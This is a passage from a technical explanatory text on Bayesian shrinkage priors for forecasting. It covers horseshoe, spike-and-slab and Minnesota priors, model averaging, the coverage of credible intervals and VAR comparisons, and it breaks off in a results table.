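The first step works even when N exceeds T, because adding V⁻¹ makes A invertible. The third step adapts the model to the sparsity of the data. If most coefficients are small relative to their local scales, g tends to be small, which shrinks all coefficients more.

The second step determines which predictors matter in the next cycle. With T = 100, σ = 1, g = 0.01 and ν_j = 1, if the latest draw of one coefficient is 0.5, the median of its new ℓ_j² is about 1,800. At that median, the next cycle would centre the coefficient at 95% of its least-squares value. If the latest draw is 0.02, the median is 4.3, and the next cycle would centre the coefficient at only 4% of its least-squares value. It would also draw the coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with a least-squares standard error of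 0.1.

A small coefficient can become large in a later cycle because the inverse gamma distribution has a long tail. In about 3% of cycles, the coefficient at 0.02 gets a local scale large enough to keep more than half of its least-squares value. Over thousands of cycles, a doubtful predictor's coefficient switches between near zero and sizeable, and the share of draws in which it is sizeable reflects the evidence for that predictor.

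The first draws depend on the starting values, so analysts discard them. Park and Casella, whose sampler for the Bayesian lasso has a similar structure, discarded 1,000 and kept 10,000. *Geometric ergodicity* means that the effect of the starting values shrinks at least as fast as a constant factor per cycle. *Geometric ergodicity of Gibbs samplers for the Horseshoe and its regularized variants* (2021) proves this for a sampler closely related to the one above. Computing time was already manageable in 2015, when Makalic and Schmidt generated 1,000 draws in 35 seconds with 1,000 predictors and 1,000 observations.

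### From draws to a forecast

Each draw contains a full set of coefficients and a noise variance. For a one-step forecast with predictor values x, the analyst

1. computes x'β for each draw,
2. adds a normal random number with that draw's variance σ², and
3. sorts the results and reads off the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

With 4,000 draws, the 95% prediction interval runs roughly from the 100th smallest value to the 100th largest. Simulation error in each endpoint is about 0.04 standard deviations of the forecast distribution if the draws are independent, and more if successive draws are correlated, as they usually are.

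Each simulated forecast takes a draw of β and σ² from the posterior, then adds noise with variance σ² to x'β. These forecasts are draws from the posterior predictive distribution, whose variance is the posterior mean of σ² plus the posterior variance of x'β. The posterior variance of x'β includes both estimation noise and uncertainty about which predictors matter. Without the added noise, the draws would give a credible interval for the conditional mean instead.

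To forecast several steps ahead, the analyst simulates a path for each draw, keeping the coefficients fixed and adding new noise at each step. The simulated value for T + 1 becomes a lagged predictor for T + 2, and so on. Each path therefore carries its first-period error into the second period, an effect that the mpox intervals described earlier left out.

Paths also account for products of uncertain coefficients. Suppose 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 are equally plausible values for an autoregressive coefficient. Six steps ahead, the forecast keeps 26%, 53% or 100% of the current distance from the mean. The forecast distribution is therefore skewed, which its quantiles reflect but a symmetric interval around the middle value would not. The same paths give probabilities for events that span several periods. For example, the probability that inflation stays above 2% for a year is the share of paths on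 which it does.

Predictors other than lags of y also need simulated future values, for instance from a VAR. Direct forecasts, which Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn use, avoid this simulation. But the standard likelihood ignores the overlap between direct forecast errors, so the posterior for the coefficients is usually too narrow.

### Two models and one forecast

To isolate the effect of selection uncertainty, suppose only two sets of predictors are plausible, with posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their forecasts are 10 and 14, each with a predictive standard deviation of 3.

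The averaged forecast is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 14 = 11.6. Its variance has two parts:

- within the models: 3² = 9
- between the models: 0.6 × (10 − 11.6)² + 0.4 × (14 − 11.6)² = 3.84

The total variance is 12.84, so the standard deviation is 3.58. An analyst who picks the more probable model reports a standard deviation of 3 and a 95% prediction interval from 4.1 to 15.9. Given the posterior probabilities, that interval contains the outcome only 86% of the time, because its coverage falls to 73% if the second model is right. The averaged distribution gives a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18.7. Averaging also improves the point forecast, reducing its expected squared error from 15.4 to 12.84.

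In the general rule that Hahn and Carvalho give, the posterior probability of a model is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over its coefficients. The forecast distribution is the sum of the models' forecast distributions, each multiplied by its model's posterior probability. With 130 predictors there are about 10³⁹ models, too many for a computer to list. A spike-and-slab sampler instead visits models roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. In the two-model example, about 60% of its draws would come from the first model, and the procedure for simulating forecasts would stay the same.

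The added variance depends on how much the models' forecasts differ, not on how many models are plausible. Two near-duplicate predictors may each have an inclusion probability of about a half, but while the two series move together, the forecast is nearly the same whichever one a draw includes. If the series diverge in some month, the forecasts diverge too, and that month's interval widens.

The horseshoe has no separate models to average, but its forecasts can be very similar to those from Bayesian model averaging. Carvalho and colleagues compared the two on weekly returns of 59 mutual funds, fitting to 60 weeks and predicting randomly removed returns in the next 26. The horseshoe's squared error was 7% higher than that of Bayesian model averaging, while the errors of two versions of the lasso were 25% and 112% higher.

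Averaging covers only the models the analyst allows. Katz, Medina and Weiss (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Priors in the Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model*, simulated 50 short series of proportions and fitted models with too many lags, the right number and too few. With too many lags, the root mean squared forecast error was 0.0315 under the horseshoe prior and 0.0341 under a normal prior. With the right number, the error was between 0.031 and 0.032 under all five priors. With too few, no prior could compensate for the missing lags, and the coverage of the credible intervals fell.

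### The difference from de-biasing

The de-biased lasso keeps every predictor and removes the effect of selection on one coefficient. Its interval needs no prior but gives no information about which sets of predictors are plausible.

In an example with 100 observations and 90 uncorrelated predictors, five predictors have a coefficient of 0.5 and the rest are irrelevant. Forecasting with all the corrected coefficients adds about 0.9σ² to the forecast variance. Under the spike-and-slab prior from the table, the posterior variance of x'β averages about 0.16σ². The Bayesian forecast is less noisy because most draws set most of the irrelevant coefficients to zero.

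This gain comes from the prior, which assumes that about one predictor in ten matters. If that assumption is badly wrong, the credible intervals can be wrong too. Theorems on their coverage hold only under conditions on the prior and on sparsity. Specialised priors for VARs, such as the Minnesota prior, build in knowledge about lags instead.

### Selecting variables after the fit

Forecasters often want few predictors because small models are easier to explain and cheaper to maintain. A common rule keeps every predictor with an inclusion probability above a half. Hahn and Carvalho show that this rule can be unstable, using US crime data with 47 observations and 15 predictors. Under one prior, four predictors had inclusion probabilities of 0.51 or 0.52, and the rule kept 11 predictors in all. Under another prior, those four had probabilities between 0.39 and 0.45, and the rule kept seven.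 An averaged forecast changes only gradually as a probability falls from 0.52 to 0.40, whereas the rule drops the predictor entirely once its probability falls below a half.

If the analyst then refits a model with only the chosen predictors and reports its interval, the variance between models is left out. In the two-model example, 3.58 falls back to 3. As with refitting after the lasso, the new interval also fails to account for the predictors having been chosen with the same data. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (2017) describes this problem for models chosen by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of predictors. Prediction intervals from these models tend to be too short and to contain the outcome too rarely. A Bayesian refit does not help, because its posterior is calculated as if the chosen set were certain.

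Selection can also make point forecasts worse. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) tested many selection methods on simulated and real data and found that the full model average generally predicted best. Choosing among many models by their cross-validation score often led to a poor model, because the best score was partly due to luck.

They recommend projection for analysts who need a smaller model. The analyst fits the full model first and then, for each posterior draw, finds the parameters of the small model that come closest to the full model's predictions. With normal noise, this means regressing the fitted values Xβ, rather than y, on the chosen predictors X_S. If β_S denotes the resulting coefficients, the small model's noise variance is

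σ_S² = σ² + ||Xβ − X_Sβ_S||²/T.

The dropped predictors' contribution in that draw becomes noise. In the example with 90 predictors, projecting onto the five relevant ones raises the noise variance to about 1.14σ², so the interval keeps much of the uncertainty about the other 85. The small model requires no new prior and does not reuse y.

McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in projection predictive inference*, describe a version that projects all the draws onto a single set of coefficients. This speeds up the search for a good subset but makes the forecast distribution less flexible, so they prefer to use more projected draws for the final inference.

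Even projecting every draw loses information about how uncertainty changes over time, because it adds the same noise variance at every date. If two models that usually agree differ by 4 this month, the projected interval allows only for their average disagreement. The full posterior uses this month's predictor values, so an analyst can publish the short list of predictors as a summary and take the prediction interval from the full model.

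## When credible intervals cover the truth

A 95% credible interval need not contain a fixed true coefficient in 95% of repeated samples, and its coverage can be far lower.

### The average behind the 95%

In the first section's Bayesian example, a coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and its least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The posterior mean is half the least-squares estimate, and the 95% credible interval is ± 0.69 around it. If the true coefficient is 1, the least-squares estimate averages 1, but the centre of the credible interval averages 0.5 because it still has shrinkage bias. The interval covers a true coefficient of 0 in 99% of samples, 0.5 in 96%, 1 in 78% and 1.5 in 41%.

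A 95% credible interval contains the true coefficient 95% of the time, on average over the prior. Suppose a computer repeatedly draws a coefficient from the prior, simulates data with it and calculates the interval. Among the trials that produce a given data set, the coefficients follow the posterior, so 95% of them lie in the interval. This holds for every data set, and therefore for all trials together. But if the coefficients really have a standard deviation of 1, twice what the prior assumes, average coverage falls to 78%.

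A regression with many predictors contains information about how large coefficients typically are, so the analyst can estimate the prior from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. Lee and Deb (2026), in *Parametric Mean-Field Empirical Bayes in High-dimensional Linear Regression*, show how to calibrate the estimated prior so that its intervals are valid under the posterior based on the true prior. Their result requires the number of predictors, N, to grow more slowly than T^(2/3), where T is the number of observations. For 240 months of data, T^(2/3) is about 39. With more predictors, their estimate of the prior converges too slowly, so they propose de-biasing it.

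When the number of predictors, N, is fixed, more data also correct the undercoverage. In the example, quadrupling the data raises coverage for a true coefficient of 1 from 78% to 88%, and sixteen times the data raises it to 93%. More generally, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that as the number of observations, T, grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimate, and credible intervals approach confidence intervals. The theorem does not apply when N exceeds T.

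Sparse priors have the same weakness in a different form. The table gives the coverage of equal-tailed 95% credible intervals under the three priors from the previous section. The predictors are uncorrelated, with T = 100 and σ = 1, so one standard error is 0.1.

| True coefficient | Laplace | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 41% | 46% |
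| 0.2 | 59% | 63% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 80% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 90% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 94% | 90% |

The Laplace prior subtracts about 0.2 from every large coefficient, so its coverage stays near 48% however strong the signal. Coverage under the other two priors is poor for coefficients of one to three standard errors, which they shrink as if they were noise, but it recovers as the signal grows.

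If the spike-and-slab prior is exactly right, its intervals contain about 97% of all coefficients but only about 73% of the non-zero ones. The overall figure exceeds 95% because the intervals almost never miss a zero.

### Theorems for spike-and-slab and Laplace priors

A posterior concentrates at a given rate if nearly all its draws lie within a distance of the true β that shrinks at that rate as the sample grows. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, prove that posteriors from well-chosen spike-and-slab priors concentrate about as fast as the lasso converges, with the total squared error of a typical draw of order σ²s log N/T. They assume that the predictors are fixed, the noise is normal, and no small group of predictors is nearly collinear. The prior must also make large models unlikely, so that each extra predictor lowers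 the prior probability by a factor that is a power of N.

A posterior can concentrate near β and still be too narrow to include it, so concentration alone does not guarantee coverage. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart show that the posterior is approximately a mixture of normal distributions, one for each plausible set of predictors, centred on the least-squares estimate for that set. If every non-zero coefficient is larger in absolute value than a certain multiple of σ√(s log N/T), only the true set remains, and the credible intervals for its coefficients have the right coverage. With T = 240, N = 130 and s = 5, σ√(s log N/T) alone is about five standard errors, so Pötscher and Leeb's objection to the oracle property applies here too.

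The Laplace prior does much worse when its scale matches a well-tuned lasso. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated predictors are all irrelevant, and λ is √(2 log N) = 3.7 standard errors. The lasso sets every coefficient to zero in about 80% of samples. A draw from the posterior has a total squared error of about 140 squared standard errors, because each of the 1,000 coefficients is a little off. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart prove that this gap persists in large samples, and call the full posterior useless for measuring uncertainty. The prior's single scale has to both shrink the irrelevant coefficients and describe the relevant ones.

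### The horseshoe's blind spot

The horseshoe posterior also concentrates at a rate of order s log N in total squared error, measured in squared standard errors, according to the review *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021). Van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2016), in *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe*, work out which coefficients its intervals cover. Their setting corresponds to uncorrelated predictors with known σ. If every coefficient and the global scale g are measured in standard errors, the answer depends on two boundaries:

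- Coefficients no larger than a multiple of g are small, and the intervals cover nearly all of them.
- Coefficients above √(2 log(1/g)) are large, and the intervals cover nearly all of these too.
- Between the two, the intervals miss with probability approaching one.

The positive results allow the analyst to widen the intervals by a constant factor. The negative result holds whatever the factor.

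In the table above, g is 0.1 standard errors, which puts the upper boundary at 2.1 standard errors, or a coefficient of 0.21. Coverage is indeed lowest for coefficients around 0.1 and 0.2, but at about 50% it is well above the theoretical limit of zero. With 1,000 predictors of which ten matter, g should be about 0.02 according to the theory, which raises the upper boundary to 2.8 standard errors. If the analyst estimates g from the data, the theorem guarantees coverage only above √(2 log N), or 3.7 standard errors.

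Few of the horseshoe intervals that exclude zero belong to irrelevant predictors, so a forecaster can trust the horseshoe more when it identifies a predictor as relevant than when it does not.

These theorems assume normal noise. With heavy-tailed noise, *Robust Bayesian high-dimensional variable selection and inference with the horseshoe family* (2025) reports that robust versions of the horseshoe had coverage of around 95% in simulations, with narrower and more accurate intervals than the standard versions.

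### Why no interval can be short and always valid

Better priors cannot remove this blind spot. A true coefficient of zero and one of exactly one standard error produce such similar data that the probability of any event differs between them by at most 38 percentage points. If an interval contains one standard error in 95% of samples when that is the true value, it must also contain it in at least 57% of samples when the true value is zero. So an interval that is valid for every coefficient cannot shrink to almost nothing when a predictor is irrelevant. The horseshoe interval comes close to doing so. In the example, when the least-squares estimate is 0, the horseshoe interval is ± 0.05, compared with ± 0.196 for least squares.

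The conflict is sharper for the whole vector β. An estimator that exploits sparsity has a total squared error of order s log(N/s), in squared standard errors. Van der Pas and colleagues cite a proof that a region valid for every β must have a squared diameter of at least order √N. With N = 10,000 and s = 5, these two quantities are 38 and 100. The region must be this large because the sum of N squared noise terms varies by about √(2N) from sample to sample, which hides many small coefficients even when their combined size is large. An analyst who wants regions that adapt to sparsity must therefore permanently exclude some vectors β, as *Contributed Discussion to Uncertainty Quantification for the Horseshoe* (2017) points out.

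The limit also applies to the de-biased lasso, whose intervals are as wide for irrelevant predictors as for relevant ones. Van der Pas and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and think it may be reasonable to give up some coverage for some shrinkage. Even with the extra width, the de-biased lasso is valid only for sparse β.

### A posterior corrected for one coefficient

An analyst interested in one coefficient can choose a prior that leaves it alone and shrinks the rest. Yang (2017), in *Posterior Asymptotic Normality for an Individual Coordinate in High-dimensional Linear Regression*, does this by changing variables. Let γ_k = X_j'X_k/||X_j||² be the slope from regressing predictor k on predictor j, and define

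β_j* = β_j + Σ_{k≠j} γ_kβ_k.

This is the slope on predictor j when it also picks up the effects of the predictors correlated with it. The likelihood splits into one factor that contains only β_j* and another that contains only the other coefficients. If their priors are independent, so are their posteriors. With σ known and a flat prior on β_j*, each draw takes three steps:

1. Regress y and every other predictor on X_j, and keep the residuals. Draw the other coefficients from the posterior for these residuals, under a sparse prior.
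2. Draw β_j* from a normal distribution with mean X_j'y/||X_j||² and standard deviation σ/||X_j||.
3. Subtract Σγ_kβ_k from β_j*, using the coefficients from step 1. The result is a draw of β_j.

On average over step 2, the draw equals X_j'(y − X_{−j}β_{−j})/||X_j||². This is the shorter formula for the de-biased lasso, with the nodewise residuals z_j replaced by X_j and the lasso estimate by a posterior draw. The nodewise regression removes the other predictors from X_j, whereas step 1 removes X_j from the other predictors. Both methods shrink the other coefficients but not the estimate of β_j.

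Errors in the other coefficients still affect the posterior of β_j through γ_k, so Yang requires every γ_k to be at most of order √(log N/T), which is 0.14 for 130 predictors and 240 months. Many macroeconomic series are far more correlated than that. If the γ_k meet this condition and s log N/√T is small, as for the de-biased lasso, the posterior of β_j is approximately normal and centred on an efficient estimate. Yang uses a normal prior for β_j* instead of a flat one, and its variance has to be large or the shrinkage bias returns.

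Yang's sparse prior is hard to compute with. Castillo, L'Huillier and colleagues (2024), in *A variational Bayes approach to inference for low-dimensional parameters*, replace the posterior in step 1 with a variational approximation, the closest distribution in a family that is easy to handle. Their mean-field family treats all coefficients as independent. Using this approximation for every coefficient makes the intervals too narrow. For example, if two coefficients have a posterior correlation of −0.9, the mean-field interval is 44% as wide as it should be and covers the true value about 61% of the time. They draw β_j* from its exact posterior and use the approximation only for the other coefficients.

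They compared the result with the plain mean-field method and two versions of the de-biased lasso. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 500 simulated data sets, with average width in brackets. Every pair of predictors has the correlation shown.

| T, N, s and correlation | Corrected variational | Plain mean-field | Zhang and Zhang | Javanmard and Montanari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
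| 100, 1,000, 3; 0 | 95% (0.40) | 95% (0.40) | 89% (0.47) | 98% (0.85) |
| 400, 1,500, 32; 0.25 | 99% (0.33) | 75% (0.20) | 85% (0.25) | 64% (0.66) |
| 500, 1,000, 10; 0.5 | 99% (0.34) | 71% (0.18) | 96% (0.27) | 67% (0.62) |
| 200, 800, 10; 0.9 | 100% (1.87) | 1% (0.28) | 94% (1.06) | 26% (1.44) |

The corrected method's coverage never falls below the nominal level here, but it is too high when the predictors are correlated. In the last row, Zhang and Zhang's intervals are 44% narrower and their coverage is still close to 95%. The rows of X are independent in all these designs, so we can infer little from them about time series.

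### Correcting every draw

Chen, Fang and Liu (2025), in *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression*, leave the prior as it is and correct its posterior afterwards. They take a draw β from any posterior and replace it with

β + Θ̂ Σ_t w_t x_t(y_t − x_t'β),

where Θ̂ comes from nodewise regressions. The weights w_t are random, with an average of 1/T, and the analyst redraws them for each β. With equal weights this would be the de-biased lasso formula, applied to a posterior draw.

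The random weights are essential because they supply the uncertainty once the correction has removed most of the prior's influence. If N is below T, Θ̂ can be the exact inverse of Σ̂. Equal weights would then turn every draw into the same least-squares estimate, and the corrected distribution would have no spread.

One simulation uses the predictors from a study of economic growth in 90 countries. The coefficient of interest, on initial GDP, is −0.46, and there are 60 other predictors. Nominal 95% intervals covered it 2% of the time with a spike-and-slab prior and 52% with the horseshoe. After correction, coverage was 91% and 90%, about the same as the de-biased lasso's 90%. The correction moved the average horseshoe estimate from −0.15 to about −0.41.

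Correcting the posterior sometimes gives better coverage than the de-biased lasso. In a design with 100 observations, 100 correlated predictors and a true coefficient of 1, the corrected intervals covered the true value 89% of the time, compared with 59% for the de-biased lasso. However, the corrected distribution is no longer the posterior of any one model, so Bayesian theory no longer guarantees that decisions based on it are optimal. Yang's approach keeps that guarantee because it makes the correction part of the prior.

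### Dependent data

Chen, Fang and Liu assume independent observations, and their weights do not account for covariances over time. In the earlier example where predictor and noise both have persistence 0.6, their intervals would therefore cover the truth about 82% of the time, the same as de-biased intervals with the usual standard error. Weights that are similar for neighbouring dates might fix this, but their theorems do not apply to that case.

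Lahiry and Tieplova's de-biased ridge estimator allows persistent predictors. If the coefficients have a normal prior and the penalty matches the prior's variance, the ridge estimate is the posterior mean, so their correction de-biases a posterior mean. They use this link to prove, for normal priors, a formula for the posterior mean's error that earlier Bayesian work had only conjectured.

In the simple case described earlier, with independent observations, twice as many observations as predictors, and coefficients of 1 or −1, the de-biased interval is ± 1.65. The credible interval is narrower, at ± 1.26, but still covers the true coefficient about 96% of the time because coefficients of this size are typical under the prior. If one coefficient were 2 instead, its credible interval would cover it only 81% of the time, while its de-biased interval would still cover it 95% of the time.

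### The case for judging forecasts instead

Many Bayesians would reply that a forecaster never observes β but does observe whether outcomes fall inside the prediction intervals. They would therefore judge forecasts by predictive calibration, meaning that 95% intervals should contain 95% of outcomes, and events forecast with a probability of 30% should happen 30% of the time.

The reply is strong because coefficients that credible intervals miss often matter little to a forecast. Suppose ten uncorrelated predictors each have a coefficient of 0.15, in the middle of the range where horseshoe intervals tend to miss the truth, and the model shrinks all ten to zero. The missed signal adds 0.225 to a noise variance of 1. If the model's estimate of σ² includes this extra variance, as residual variance estimates tend to, the prediction interval is ± 2.17 and covers 95% of outcomes on average. Even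 if the model used σ² = 1, coverage would be 92%.

Theory also supports the reply. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart show that suitable sparse priors estimate the fitted values Xβ at nearly the best possible rate, even when the predictors are so correlated that no method could recover β itself. Polson and colleagues restate a theorem that, when a coefficient is truly zero, the predictive density approaches the true density faster under a horseshoe prior than under a Laplace or normal prior.

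The best amount of shrinkage also depends on what the model is used for. In *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025) used estimated error to select the prior's strength, the lag length and the estimator for 1,000 seven-variable VARs fitted to US data. They did this once for forecasts and once for impulse responses, which trace the effect of a shock over time. The choices for the two uses were quite different, and they recommend against using forecast performance to choose a model for impulse responses.

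However, intervals that are calibrated on average can still cover too few outcomes when the predictors together imply an unusually high or low outcome, as described earlier for the lasso. If the combined effect of the ten predictors is two standard deviations above its mean, the ± 2.17 interval covers only 89% of outcomes. A correct prior does not prevent this, because the coverage it guarantees is an average over many possible values of β, while a forecaster faces the same β every month.

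The reply also fails when the question is about a single coefficient, such as the effect of a higher interest rate on an inflation forecast. The uncorrected posterior for that coefficient can be badly misleading, as the growth simulation shows.

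## Bayesian shrinkage in time-series forecasting

The priors described so far start by treating all predictors alike. In a VAR, however, a series' own recent past tends to predict it better than its distant past or the past of other series, and forecasters build this into the prior. Economic shocks are also larger in some years than in others, so forecasters let the noise variance change over time.

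### The Minnesota prior

Economists have used the Minnesota prior since the 1980s. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (Gruber and Kastner, 2022) uses the version that Robert Litterman published in 1986. Every coefficient has an independent normal prior. For data in levels, such as the log of GDP, the coefficient of each series on its own first lag has a prior mean of 1, and all other coefficients have a prior mean of 0. If the coefficients equal these means, every series is a random walk, so the best forecast is no change. For growth rates, analysts usually set all the prior means to 0.

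The prior variances in the equation for series i are

- own lag l: g_own² / l²
- lag l of another series k: (g_cross² / l²) × (σ̂_i² / σ̂_k²)

where g_own and g_cross are global scales and σ̂_i² is the residual variance from a regression of series i on its own last six values. Dividing by l² makes the prior tighter at longer lags. The ratio of variances adjusts for units. If share returns typically surprise forecasters by 8 percentage points and inflation by 0.5, the ratio divides the prior standard deviation for share returns in the inflation equation by 16.

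Gruber and Kastner's fixed version sets g_own to 0.4 and g_cross to 0.063. The table shows the posterior mean as a fraction of the least-squares coefficient with these values. The calculations assume uncorrelated predictors, prior means of 0, equal residual variances and a least-squares standard error of 0.1.

| Lag | Own past | Past of another series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 29% |
| 2 | 80% | 9% |
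| 4 | 50% | 2% |

The horseshoe would give all six coefficients the same prior distribution but would shrink a strong signal very little, while the Minnesota prior shrinks a coefficient by the same proportion whatever its size. If the fourth lag of another series had a least-squares coefficient of 0.5, five standard errors from zero, its posterior mean under the Minnesota prior would be 0.012.

Gruber and Kastner estimate the two scales instead of fixing them, by giving g_own² and g_cross² their own priors. This improved their density forecasts at every lag length they tried.

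### A separate scale for each lag

Gruber and Kastner also combine the two approaches. They put the own-lag coefficients at each lag in one group and the cross-lag coefficients in another, which makes 2L groups in a VAR with L lags. Each group has its own global scale, and each coefficient keeps its local scale. The prior does not assume that distant lags matter less, but the scales are estimated from the data and can be smaller at those lags. In their US data, the estimated scales were smaller for distant lags and for cross-lag coefficients, as the Minnesota prior assumes.

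A single global scale works badly when one part of a VAR is sparse and another is not. A VAR with 20 series and one lag has 20 own-lag coefficients, most of which matter, and 380 cross-lag coefficients, most of which may not. A single scale shrinks the own-lag coefficients too much and the cross-lag coefficients too little.

In simulations with 20 series where about 90% of the cross-lag coefficients were zero, grouping reduced the horseshoe's root mean squared error for the coefficients by 21% to 26%. When most cross-lag coefficients were small but nonzero and there were at least 100 observations, the Minnesota prior with estimated scales was 4% to 5% more accurate than the grouped horseshoe.

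### Stochastic volatility

These priors act on the part of the forecast error that comes from estimating β. They reduce estimation noise but add bias where the assumed pattern is wrong. Priors with local scales also include uncertainty about which lags matter in the forecast. None of these priors reduces the new noise u_{T+1}, which is usually the largest part of the error.

Stochastic volatility gives the noise a separate variance σ_t² at each date:

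log σ_t² = μ + φ(log σ_{t−1}² − μ) + η_t,

where μ is the typical level, φ is the persistence and η_t is a normal shock. The sampler draws the whole path of σ_t² together with the coefficients. Several large errors in a row raise the latest variances, which widens the next prediction interval. To forecast further ahead, the analyst continues the equation along each simulated path, so the variance gradually returns to its usual level. With φ = 0.95 and quarterly data, half of a rise in log variance remains after about three and a half years.

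Suppose that σ is 0.5 in half of all periods and 1.5 in the other half. A 95% interval based on the average variance is ± 2.19. It covers nearly every outcome in calm periods but only 86% in turbulent ones, and the overall rate of 93% does not show this difference. A forecaster who knew σ would use ± 0.98 in calm periods and ± 2.94 in turbulent ones.

Stochastic volatility also affects the coefficient estimates, because the posterior gives less weight to observations from noisy periods. Next period's variance is uncertain, so the forecast distribution averages over normal distributions with different variances, which gives it fatter tails than a single normal distribution.

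In a VAR, the errors of different series are also correlated. Gruber and Kastner express each series' error as a combination of the errors of the series listed before it plus a shock with its own variance that changes over time. With 21 series, this adds 210 coefficients, which also need a prior.

### Five shrinkage methods on simulated VARs

Katz and Weiss (2025), in *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models*, compared ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 0.1, nonparametric shrinkage, and three Bayesian methods, each with a different prior (horseshoe, Laplace, or normal with a standard deviation of 1). Nonparametric shrinkage uses a formula to shrink the sample covariances, then computes the coefficients from them. For ridge and nonparametric shrinkage, the 95% intervals are the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, which come from refitting the model to 30 resamples of the data,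 each built from four-period blocks.

The true model always had one lag and constant noise variance. Katz and Weiss tested three settings, fitting four lags to 3 series, one lag to 20 series, and four lags to 20 series. In each setting they simulated 50 data sets, each with 180 observations for fitting and 20 for one-step forecasts. The table gives the coverage of the intervals for all coefficients, with average width in brackets.

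| Method | 3 series, 4 lags | 20 series, 1 lag | 20 series, 4 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 97.2% (0.19) | 94.7% (0.20) | 97.5% (0.17) |
| Laplace | 94.3% (0.31) | 95.1% (0.22) | 96.3% (0.43) |
| Normal | 93.6% (0.32) | 94.9% (0.23) | 95.5% (0.46) |
| Nonparametric shrinkage | 85.7% (0.20) | 94.4% (0.24) | 88.2% (0.20) |
| Ridge | 90.4% (0.26) | 84.0% (0.17) | 84.5% (0.18) |

Nonparametric shrinkage produces short intervals with low coverage when the model has too many lags. Its coverage for the non-zero coefficients is 70% with 3 series and 67% with 20. The low coverage is probably due to shrinkage bias, which a bootstrap standard error does not include.

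The horseshoe's intervals are even shorter in both of those settings, yet their overall coverage is above 97% because most of the coefficients are zero and the intervals almost always cover the zero coefficients. Their coverage of non-zero coefficients is 84% with 3 series and 86% with 20.

The normal prior covers well because it barely shrinks. Its intervals imply standard errors of about 0.12 in the largest model, so a prior standard deviation of 1 keeps almost 99% of each estimated coefficient. This weak shrinkage makes the forecasts less accurate. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, and the root mean squared forecast error was 0.342 for the horseshoe, about 0.365 for ridge and nonparametric shrinkage, 0.404 for the Laplace prior and 0.418 for the normal prior. Estimation error therefore added about 17% to the noise variance under the horseshoe and 75% under the normal prior.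 A tighter normal prior might have done much better, and Katz and Weiss did not include a Minnesota prior. In the other two settings, the five methods' forecast errors were within 2% of one another.

The design was also less sparse than Katz and Weiss describe. They write that 70% of the true first-lag coefficients were zero, but their separate results for zero and non-zero coefficients match the overall results only if about 30% were zero. They did not test prediction intervals.

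They also forecast four Canadian series, including employment and real wages, with 1 to 12 lags. The average root mean squared error was 0.51 for the horseshoe, 0.56 for ridge and 0.60 to 0.63 for the others. Each model forecast only four quarters, so this is weak evidence.

### Are economic data sparse?

The choice between a sparse prior such as the horseshoe and a dense one such as the Minnesota prior should depend on how many predictors matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to estimate this from the data. They used a spike-and-slab prior in which both the inclusion probability q and the slab's standard deviation c (relative to σ) are unknown. With N standardised predictors, the prior expects them to explain a share

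qNc² / (qNc² + 1)

of the variance of y. The researchers gave this share and q uniform priors. The model can therefore explain the same amount with a few large coefficients or many small ones.

Only one of their six data sets, on US crime rates, gave a clearly sparse result. For cross-country economic growth and for court rulings on government takings of property, the posterior favoured including every predictor. For monthly US industrial production, the best-fitting q was about 0.23, or 30 of the 130 predictors. The posterior did not identify which 30, and a single lasso fit does not show this selection uncertainty.

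Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. The estimates of q were close to the truth unless the predictors explained very little, in which case they were usually too low. The method also worked when the noise had fat tails and a changing variance. It may be weaker when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones, because a combination of the irrelevant ones can replace them.

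Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that a high inclusion probability need not mean that a predictor matters. In the data on US share returns, the model included two predictors in 46% and 44% of draws, but their coefficients were centred on zero even in those draws. Fava and Lopes also added two series of pure noise to each data set. The model included the noise series in 2% to 4% of draws for crime rates and 12% to 21% for industrial production and court rulings, and did poorly at excluding them in the other two data sets that Fava and Lopes examined.

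A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a least-squares coefficient is exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.1, and q is 0.5, the inclusion probability is 16% when c is 0.5 and 47% when c is 0.05. It is higher in the second case because a coefficient drawn from such a narrow slab fits the data almost as well as zero does. When the model explains the data with many small coefficients, the slab is narrow, so the data do little to rule out any predictor. Fava and Lopes also tried a slab with fatter tails, which selected fewer predictors.

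The objection weakens the claim that economic data are dense, but it matters less for forecasting, because a predictor with a near-zero coefficient hardly changes a forecast. Giannone and colleagues report that their model produced better forecasts than sparse models in all six applications.

### Density forecasts from sparse and dense priors

Gruber and Kastner compared priors by their density forecasts for 21 quarterly US series. They forecast one quarter ahead from 1980 to the first quarter of 2020, refitting every model each quarter. The score is the log of the forecast density at the actual outcome, summed over all quarters. The table gives scores relative to the fixed Minnesota prior with four lags, and higher is better.

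| Prior | 2 lags | 3 lags | 4 lags | 5 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed scales | −18.8 | −8.0 | 0 | −10.5 |
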